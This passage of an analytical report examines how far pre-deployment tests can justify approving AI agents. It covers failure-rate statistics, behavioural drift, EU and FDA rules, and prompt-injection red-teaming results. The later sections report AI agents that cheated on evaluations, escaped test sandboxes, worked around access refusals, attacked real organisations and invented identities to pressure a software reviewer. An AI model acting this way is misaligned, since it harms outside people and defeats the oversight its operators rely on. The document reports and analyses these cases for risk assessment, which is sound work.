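The formula does not include the number of possible sequences, so it gives the same 1% whether the agent has 256 or $10^{39}$. A large number of sequences therefore cannot by itself invalidate a claim about failure rates. The formula does assume that the graders recognise every failure, that the tests are independent and that the agent's failure rate stays constant. Most importantly, it assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the agent will handle in use.

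If that last assumption is slightly wrong, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose a share $q$ of the e-mails in use belong to a kind that the tests never sampled. The agent might fail on all of them, so the bound becomes

$$(1-q) \times 0.0099 + q$$

With $q$ at 5%, the bound rises from 1% to about 6%. The firm can estimate some of $q$ by counting messages from new suppliers or in new formats. It cannot estimate how many forgeries will arrive, and a forger chooses an e-mail because it works. Hayum and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted their methods beat 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although fixed tests had put the attacks' success rates near zero.

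Counting outcomes can also hide mistakes in how the agent reached them. If the agent enters an invoice before looking up the order and the two happen to match, a tester who checks only the entry will record a success. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that testing each tool separately can also miss tools used in the wrong order and unsafe states along the way. Testers could instead grade the agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists how to define an acceptable trajectory and how to measure adequate coverage as open problems.

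The finance director might also ask how likely the agent is to fail in a way nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method also used to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. The classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If three kinds of mistake had each appeared once in 300 test invoices, the chance of a new kind on the next invoice would be about 1%. The paper adds an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough.

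They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and, with the help of an AI judge, sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure began at around 15%, and the method needed about 3,000 sessions, on average, to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. The number of kinds depends on how finely one sorts them. Still, the results give little support to the hope that a coding agent's many trajectories lead to only a handful of kinds of failure, or to the view that nobody can say anything about unseen failures before release.

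The method has two limits that matter for an approval. Testers must draw the tasks from real use, or know exactly how their selection differs from it. The bound also gives every failure the same weight, so a failure too rare to show up in testing could still be ruinous. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if there is no upper limit on the harm one failure can do.

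### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Small failure rates add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once in 500 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that steps fail independently. It also gives the chance that at least one step fails, but the task can still succeed after a failed step. For example, a coding agent that receives an error message can often correct itself.

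Independence is the more doubtful assumption. An agent that misreads a contract at step 3 may act on the misreading until step 500. With the same 0.1% chance of failure at each of 500 steps, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 0.1%, if the same runs fail at every step, or as high as 50%, if no run fails more than once. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore treats multiplying the success rates of separate stages as unsafe. It also finds that a lower bound on the overall success rate is often exactly zero when it assumes nothing about how failures are related. In this example, that bound is 50% for 500 steps and zero for 1,000.

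Testers can avoid the calculation by testing whole tasks, because the results will then include any compounding. The wholesale firm did this with its 300 invoices, but those results are weaker evidence about a longer job. At four requests per invoice, the 300 successes amount to 1,200 steps without a failure, which bounds the failure rate per step at about 0.25%. If the firm then asked the agent to reconcile a year's accounts in 500 steps, the test results would be consistent with failure in as many as 71% of attempts, even if each step were as easy as those in the test.

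Similarly, what a test record shows depends on how many attempts the agent gets and whether it keeps its progress between them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit falls to 10. An agent that saves files and notes between attempts will often keep some of its progress.

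Both figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this condition.

### The comparison with employees

The wholesale firm never fully described what its accounts clerk would do or tested the clerk on 300 invoices. If approval always required a complete description, the firm couldn't employ anyone. Chen and colleagues accept the comparison and suggest that an organisation treat an agent as a "partially trusted human delegate", limit its authority and prepare to correct its mistakes.

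The comparison refutes the idea that trust requires a complete description, but employers have other grounds for trusting the clerk. The clerk could lose a job or face prosecution, has colleagues who may notice odd behaviour, and works slowly enough that a check on Friday can catch a mistake made on Monday. Hayum and colleagues note that society's laws, norms and enforcement developed around human speed, whereas agents can act faster and on a larger scale with less common sense. They also think people are, for now, much harder to manipulate than models.

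Running multiple copies of an agent adds a risk that has no close equivalent among staff. An e-mail that deceives one copy will probably deceive others with the same model and instructions, whereas a forger has to deceive each clerk separately.

Taneja and Weber prefer to compare an agent with a bank customer. The bank verifies the customer's identity when the account opens, but it also screens each later transfer, because passing the first check doesn't guarantee that a transfer on day 400 will be legitimate. This screening means the bank doesn't need a description in advance of what the customer will do. An organisation that wants to trust an agent on the same terms needs a similar check on the agent's later actions.

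### The version that survives

Deployers can also manage without predictions by limiting an agent's reach. ISACA's post recommends making sure that a misbehaving agent "cannot cause material harm". That advice weakens the post's claim that one-off assurance breaks down completely, because a limit on reach, such as the invoice agent's lack of any payment tool, is also a description of the agent, and it stays true until the agent's access rights change. Deployers can set many such limits with the sandboxes and least-privilege access that the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

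Limits on what an agent can reach remove the need to predict its actions only for the harms those limits prevent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* points out that a connection rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. Suppose the wholesale firm's harness enforced a limit of 200 invoices a week as well as the €10,000 hold. The agent could still enter €2 million of wrong invoices in a week without anyone confirming them. The finance director would probably not approve the agent on the basis of that cap alone. A tested failure rate below 1% makes approval much easier to justify, if the tests resemble actual use.

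The argument therefore still holds if premise 3 and the conclusion are narrowed. No feasible set of tests can represent the conditions of use when outsiders can change those conditions, or when users keep giving the agent new kinds of task. A description based on such tests cannot support an approval that depends on the agent never taking some harmful action it is able to take, or a failure rate for tasks unlike those the testers sampled. It can support a failure rate for a stated kind of task, with a stated margin of error, provided the organisation can tolerate the failures that remain. Richard and colleagues reach a similar position for military systems. They think the evidence cannot support broad claims about behaviour but could support narrow ones as testing methods mature.

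How much this matters depends on the agent. An assistant that browses the web and takes any request from any employee has no settled range of tasks to sample, so tests can support few of the claims its owners might want to make about its behaviour. The invoice agent's owners can use tests to support "fewer than one wrong entry in 100, on invoices like those in the test", but no number of tests can establish that it "never obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's e-mail". Even the claim about wrong entries applies only to the agent as the firm tested it in January, before its file of supplier notes began to grow.

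## When an approved agent has become a different system

The notes are one of seven things about the invoice agent that can change between its approval in January and the end of June. The others are the model, the prompt or harness, the tools, the agent's permissions, the tasks people give it and the other agents it deals with. To rely on January's test results in June, the firm needs to know which of these have changed, but some changes leave no record.

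### From January to June

In February, the AI company that supplies the model withdraws the version named in the approval. A technician switches the agent to the successor version and records the change. This is the easiest case for conventional change control. It would have been harder if the firm had asked for the supplier's "latest" model instead of a named version, because the supplier could then have replaced the model without any action by the firm.

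By March, the notes have led the agent to stop asking the clerk about small price differences. In April, a technician who is tired of questions about page layouts adds "avoid unnecessary questions" to the agent's instructions. The technician records the edit, but nobody expects it to make the agent even less likely to ask about prices, which it does.

Also in April, the maker of the accounting system updates the order search so that cancelled orders appear in the results. The tool keeps its name, so the list of four tools in the annex is still correct. But the agent can now match an invoice to an order that the firm cancelled.

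In May, the clerk starts forwarding expense claims, and an administrator gives the lookup tool access to the staff directory so that the agent can match claims to employees. The administrator records the new access, but nobody records the new task, because the clerk only forwarded e-mails. In June, the packaging supplier starts using its own AI agent to write invoices. That agent tries different wordings and finds that invoices mentioning an earlier phone call go through faster. The wholesale firm has changed nothing this time, but the invoices it receives no longer resemble the 300 in the test.

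| What changes | Who changes it | Would change control record it? | How behaviour can shift without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The AI company or a technician | Yes, if the firm fixes an exact version | The AI company updates the model behind an unchanged name |
| Prompt or harness | A technician or the harness's supplier | Usually | A rented harness updates itself |
| Tools | A technician or the tool's supplier | A new tool, yes; an altered one, only if the supplier gives notice | The same tool returns different results |
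| Memory | The agent | Only if the firm makes the notes part of the baseline | Any new note can affect later decisions |
| Permissions | An administrator | Yes | Someone adds sensitive files to a folder the agent can already read |
| Tasks | Users | Rarely | Users send new work through an existing channel |
| Contact with other agents | Other organisations | Only if it needs a new connection | The other agents change what they send |

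The firm could close some of these gaps by keeping the model version fixed, requiring its suppliers to give notice of changes and reviewing the notes every week. The gaps involving tasks and outside agents are harder to close, because the clerk doesn't think of forwarding an e-mail as changing a system, and the packaging supplier has no duty to tell the firm how it writes its invoices.

An outsider can also change an agent deliberately through its memory. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, warns that lasting memory lets attackers plant material long before it has any effect. A forger might write in February that a supplier's bank details will change in June. If the agent saves this as a note, a forged invoice in June will look like one the firm was expecting.

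### Measurements of drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an agent acts, whether or not anyone has changed the model. Researchers also use "drift" for other things, including variation between repeated runs, changes during one long session and agents overstepping their limits. An official who approved an agent in January mostly wants to know whether it acts differently in June.

To answer that, the official first needs to know how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The experimenters gave two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, five kinds of prompt, 20 or 30 times for each combination of model and prompt. They repeated some prompts exactly, slightly reworded others, and sometimes fed a model's previous answer back to it. They tested the models with randomness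 set to zero and at a moderate level. The models had no tools and no job to do, so the results are weak evidence of how much an agent would vary, but the same procedure would work for an agent.

Suppose the invoice agent had halved its questions about small price differences instead of stopping them, so that it referred 15% of such invoices to the clerk instead of 30%. If the firm compares $n$ invoices from January with $n$ from June, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of

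$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{n}}$$

With 20 such invoices a week, comparing one week from each period gives a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a fall of 15 points could easily be chance. Comparing four weeks from each reduces the standard error to 6.5 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A firm that looks only at weekly figures might never notice the fall.

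Long sessions can change how a model responds even if nobody edits anything. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models from ten organisations on the accumulated text of a long coding session and found that they did not reliably keep their usual helpful-assistant manner. Shortening the history, as harnesses do to save space, did not reliably restore it, but inserting one short exchange did. In chat without tools, models with a long history broke instructions about output format and wrote longer answers.

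The main results come from one session, with two more as a check, although the researchers also released 57 sessions from 29 donors. The size of the effect depended on which judge scored the answers, and the scores measure the manner of the answers rather than decisions. The finding hardly affects the invoice agent if it starts afresh with each e-mail. It would matter more if the firm asked for a whole year's accounts in one session, because a badly formatted entry could fail in the accounting system.

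*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents went beyond what they had authority to do with data and tools, or in the scope and timing of their work. Its experimenters ran each task four times. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. For comparison, if every task had carried the same 20% risk in each run, the figure would have been

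$$\frac{0.2}{1-(1-0.2)^4} \approx 34\%$$

The overstepping therefore happened mostly on particular tasks that triggered it repeatedly. Testers should see the problem quickly if they include such tasks. But the fault is stable and was present from the start, so an official can't learn from it how an agent changes between January and June.

The most alarming numbers come from *Agent Drift* (2026), which simulated 847 workflows and found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. At 40 invoices a working day, the invoice agent would reach that median on its second day. The decline sped up with further interactions, and by 500, drift had affected 53.2% of simulated financial-analysis systems and 31.8% of those for enterprise automation. These percentages follow from the simulation's design, although Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) cite the work as an "empirical study" in *AI Agents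 Under EU Law*. Agents may drift more on open-ended tasks than on structured ones, as the simulation suggests, but its rates are not a sound basis for deciding how long an approval lasts.

Evidence from observed deployments is more anecdotal than statistical. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Later in the month, it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved considerably. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live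 fish.

The move to the newspaper is the most useful evidence for an approving official because the system stayed the same while its users changed. However, there was only one shop at each site and no controlled comparison. Together with the laboratory studies, the move shows that an agent can behave very differently in new surroundings or after a long session. None of these studies followed an agent like the wholesale firm's through six months of ordinary use, so the firm would have to measure its own drift rate.

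### What EU law treats as a new system

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule for when a changed high-risk AI system counts as a new one. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

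Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 43*, providers carry out the conformity assessment for most Annex III systems themselves. Biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body, and systems covered by product-safety law are assessed as part of the product's existing procedure. The Commission warns that this text does not yet include amendments from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that revised the Act.

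A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on the market or into use that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

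Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". For other changes, it sets a lower threshold than the article, including any that "may affect" compliance. The article is the binding text, but a cautious provider might test a change even if it only suspects a problem.

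The invoice agent is probably outside these rules. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, an accounting agent is high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. The invoice agent could become high-risk as soon as the firm asked it which customers, some of them sole traders, may pay 30 days after delivery. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a business that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and its work on this subject received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

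Suppose instead that a software company sells an agent that rates sole traders' credit, and has assessed it as high-risk. Lenders' staff often overrule its low ratings for bakeries, so the agent saves a note about this and starts rating bakeries higher. Is the note a substantial modification?

Nannini and colleagues would not count learning within a session, or looking things up in documents, as substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They regard retraining on users' data as a possible substantial modification, and put lasting memory that gradually shifts an agent's behaviour among the hardest cases. The note changes none of the model's parameters, but it changes how the agent carries out its function, which is how the recital describes learning.

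The answer should depend on what the provider documented. Article 43 exempts changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider must have documented both that the agent keeps notes and how those notes may change its ratings. If the documentation allows only notes about document layouts, the bakery note is unforeseen, and it probably affects accuracy. If the provider had allowed adjustments of up to five points per trade and tested them, the note could fall within the plan.

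Another hard case arises if the credit agent can search an open directory of tools. While rating a plumber, it finds a tool that collects online customer reviews, and it lowers the rating because of them. Nannini and colleagues regard choosing from a documented list of tools as anticipated behaviour, but an open directory is not such a list. The provider foresaw that the agent would find tools, but not that it would judge people by their reviews. The purpose is still credit rating, but compliance probably suffers because nobody has checked the reviews for accuracy or bias. CERRE includes added tools and data sources among the changes that could affect compliance.

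It is less clear who must act. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a system becomes its new provider, but here neither the software company nor the lender chose the tool. CERRE raises a similar problem with general-purpose agents that end up doing high-risk work without anyone deploying them for it, and asks for official guidance on who is responsible.

In the last case, the share of applications that the credit agent refers to a person falls from 20% to 12% over six months, with no update or note to explain it. The definition covers "a change" and does not require it to be deliberate, so drift could qualify, but it is hard to say when the change happened. EU product law, from which the Act takes the concept, developed around events such as software updates. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, sets three conditions: the product's function or performance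 changes in an unanticipated way, the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the product available or puts it into service. A drifting agent may meet the first two conditions without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent is still within the assessed limits cannot show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends heavily on the drift being untraceable. They also describe how a provider can make drift traceable by saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the baseline, and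 reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. A provider that does this has a reasonable answer to their objection, though they add that good methods for evaluating agents hardly exist yet.

Small planned changes can add up in the same way. If a provider reassesses the credit agent only when an update lowers its accuracy by at least two percentage points, five updates that each lower it by half a point will reduce it by 2.5 points without triggering a reassessment. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has become substantial, though it notes that this would add to the compliance burden. It would otherwise leave routine updates alone, which its corporate members presumably prefer.

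Providers also influence the outcome through how broadly they write the first assessment. A provider could list so many expected changes that almost no later change would count as unforeseen. But it would then have to show that the agent complies under all of them, and no feasible set of tests could show that for an agent whose users and surroundings keep changing.

### Monitoring after sale

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for relying largely on reports that companies make before a product reaches the market. The authorities may receive information that was accurate when the provider sent it but does not cover what the agent later does in use. Providers must update their documents, but can generally do so through periodic reports. In their view, this approach assumes that a system has clear limits at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable.

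The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after the initial assessment. Under Article 72, providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Other articles require continuous risk management, automatic logs and consistent accuracy over the same period. Providers must also report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data, inspect premises unannounced, see source code under certain conditions, and order a system off the market.

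This reply shows that the Act isn't static, but Gardhouse and colleagues don't quite claim that it is, and they describe most of these powers themselves. The reply is less effective against their complaint about what regulators can see. The provider keeps most of the monitoring data, usually did the first assessment itself, and must also judge whether a later change is substantial. Authorities learn of problems mostly from complaints or from serious incidents with an established link to the system. If the credit agent gradually refers fewer applications to people, it might produce hundreds of slightly worse ratings without causing a serious incident.

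Data protection law already covers some of the same changes. In February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority published guidance saying that organisations must separate an agent's memory by user and purpose, strictly limit how long they keep it, and be able to erase it. These rules protect the people named in the notes, and they would also limit how far old notes can change an agent's behaviour. They apply to the invoice agent whenever its notes contain personal data, even though the agent isn't high-risk.

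The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A summary by another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for systems under product-safety law. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that their conclusion about drifting agents was "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". The postponement, which EU governments approved on 29 June, has since made it a future risk for most providers. Nobody will know for some time how regulators treat memory or drift in a real case.

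### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with planned changes more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without asking again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022.

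For example, the manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one in 500 fresh scans, with hospitals keeping the old version if it doesn't. The FDA advises manufacturers to include a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and they cannot use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

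The EU's exception for changes determined in advance is similar, but in the US a regulator reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, most providers of Annex III systems would write and approve their own plans. A company that expects to change its model several times a year might still welcome outside review, because it would settle beforehand which changes require a new assessment.

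An update that follows a declared plan can still cause problems in connected systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it under a declared plan, and its ratings improve for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

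The wholesale firm could write a plan for several changes to the invoice agent. It knows it will have to replace the model, edit the instructions and add suppliers, and it can set a test for each. But if the firm demands another 300 correct entries out of 300, a model that gets one invoice in 500 wrong will fail about 45% of the time, since $1 - 0.998^{300} \approx 0.45$. A model that makes four times as many mistakes will still pass about 9% of the time. A better test would use more invoices, allow a few errors and include plenty of awkward cases.

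The firm cannot list the notes in advance, because the agent writes them in response to whatever suppliers send. It could instead limit what the notes may contain and plan to rerun the test with the current notes once a month. To cover altered tools, it could also plan a test whenever the accounting system's maker announces an update. In both cases the firm would approve a way of checking changes it cannot yet describe, which is looser than the FDA's list of specific modifications.

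A list of planned changes works least well for new tasks and outside agents. The firm might have foreseen expense claims in January if anyone had asked the clerk, but reading them is a different purpose and deserves its own decision. The firm has no say in how the packaging supplier's agent writes invoices and can only watch for the effects. Such a list would also be of little use for an assistant that takes any request from any employee. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems often have no initial conformity assessment that fixes their purpose, so there is nothing to compare a new task with.

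## How well tests before deployment have predicted agents' conduct

A firm that retests its agent after every change assumes that an agent that does well in tests will also do well in use. Researchers can check this assumption when someone publishes a test result and others later observe the same agent, or a closely related one, under different conditions. For each study, this section compares what the earlier result would have led an approving official to expect with what the agent then did. Most of the evidence concerns outsiders trying to take control of an agent, and agents overstepping their instructions on their own.

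### Attacks by outsiders

An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent does an ordinary job, such as handling e-mail, and comes across text containing harmful instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks fairly well, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time.

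CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in one simulated workplace and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. The agent had not changed since the first test, in which 11% of attacks succeeded, but that test used only attacks older than the model. An official who relied on it would have underestimated how often new attacks could succeed.

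CAISI also found that attackers were more likely to succeed if they could try repeatedly. It chose five tasks that an attacker might set, such as running a malicious program, and made 25 attempts at each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% over repeated attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the probability of all 25 failing would have been $0.43^{25}$, or less than one in a billion. The smaller rise suggests that the agent repeatedly resisted some tasks but was easily made to carry out others. The malicious program had a high success rate and an elaborate theft of files had a low one, so an official needs the results for each kind of harm.

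Even specialists can misjudge the weaknesses they find. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the examiners found two security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with prompt injection, and their attack succeeded about half the time. An approval based on their first judgement would have treated the flaws as harmless.

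A later study with many more attackers, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included agents that used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

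About 3% of attack attempts succeeded, and every model was compromised at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such differences can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt.

If the wholesale firm's agent ran on Opus 4.5, malicious e-mails might succeed less often than the 0.5% measured in the contest. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a forger writing to the invoices mailbox would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

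However, the 0.5% includes clumsy attempts by beginners. In the final results, contestants found at least one way past Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. That figure is more relevant if the approval depends on stopping a skilled and patient forger. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

A good result for one model is also weak evidence about another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made up of attacks that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. General ability does not reliably predict resistance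 to attack either, as the correlation between them was weak and not statistically significant.

Newer models resist known attacks better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model OpenAI released in September 2026, reports two results on prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

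At OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% per attack, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. An official who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have expected little more than a third of the 8.5% that Gray Swan estimated. The two tests used different scenarios and attacks, so both figures may be accurate. But Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, and CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that attackers who had studied Astra could succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

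### What operators believed in July 2026

Tests of resistance to attackers don't show whether an agent will exceed its limits without an attacker's influence. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action an agent took to achieve its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

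A few days later, agents in one of AISI's own evaluations acted outside the test's scope on the live internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had told seven models to break into simulated company networks, in a total of 122 runs. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

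In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

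AISI's findings on cheating would have led an official to expect some out-of-scope actions, but AISI says it did not anticipate how far they would go. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had not set up live monitoring for this evaluation. The first such action took place on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July.

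Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises incidents that two AI companies disclosed in the same month. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, reported a break-in by AI agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security evaluations. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations. A misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet.

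The operators were wrong about different things. OpenAI's agents got through its barrier. Anthropic's environment was more open than it should have been. AISI knew its agents could reach the internet but misjudged what they would do there.

A second outside tester reported further cases on 4 August, the day AISI published its account, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI responded to the events of July partly by changing its models' training environments. It held back a large training run until 28 August, when it says it had new safety and security requirements in place.

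These incidents are weaker evidence against testing than they first appear. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, found the conduct in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising" because the agent had open internet access and its filters were disabled. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made the task falsely appear impossible to solve within scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. The incidents don't show how often an agent with its usual filters and a solvable task would behave the same way. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

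Mistakes in the set-up do not explain every case, because in some of AISI's runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

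An official also approves an agent together with its surroundings, so a prediction can be wrong if the official misunderstands those surroundings, even if the model behaves exactly as it did in testing. If a technician accidentally gave the wholesale firm's invoice agent access to every mailbox, the January test results would not show what it might do with the managing director's e-mail.

AISI made a similar mistake in a later test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while Sol failed every time.

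The test measured what the models could do when asked to attack, with their safeguards off and no human defenders, so it does not show what they would do unprompted. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If a specialist in testing dangerous agents can overlook such a misconfiguration, an ordinary firm probably can too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

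### Tests that grew out of the incidents

Testers can use an incident to design a better test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted decoys in the surrounding software. An agent that attacked a decoy could steal the answer without solving the problem. With safeguards off and maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises for this test, although its training does penalise unauthorised actions.

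Astra also did better in other tests in OpenAI's system card, but it did worse in a test by AISI in which agents had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something it should not have.

| Conduct | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a decoy outside its assigned target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access refusal | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
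| Tries to get past an automated reviewer that has said no | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office software, despite rules on asking first | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completes an out-of-scope attack on public software | AISI, as reported by Help Net Security | 6.3% | 29.2% |

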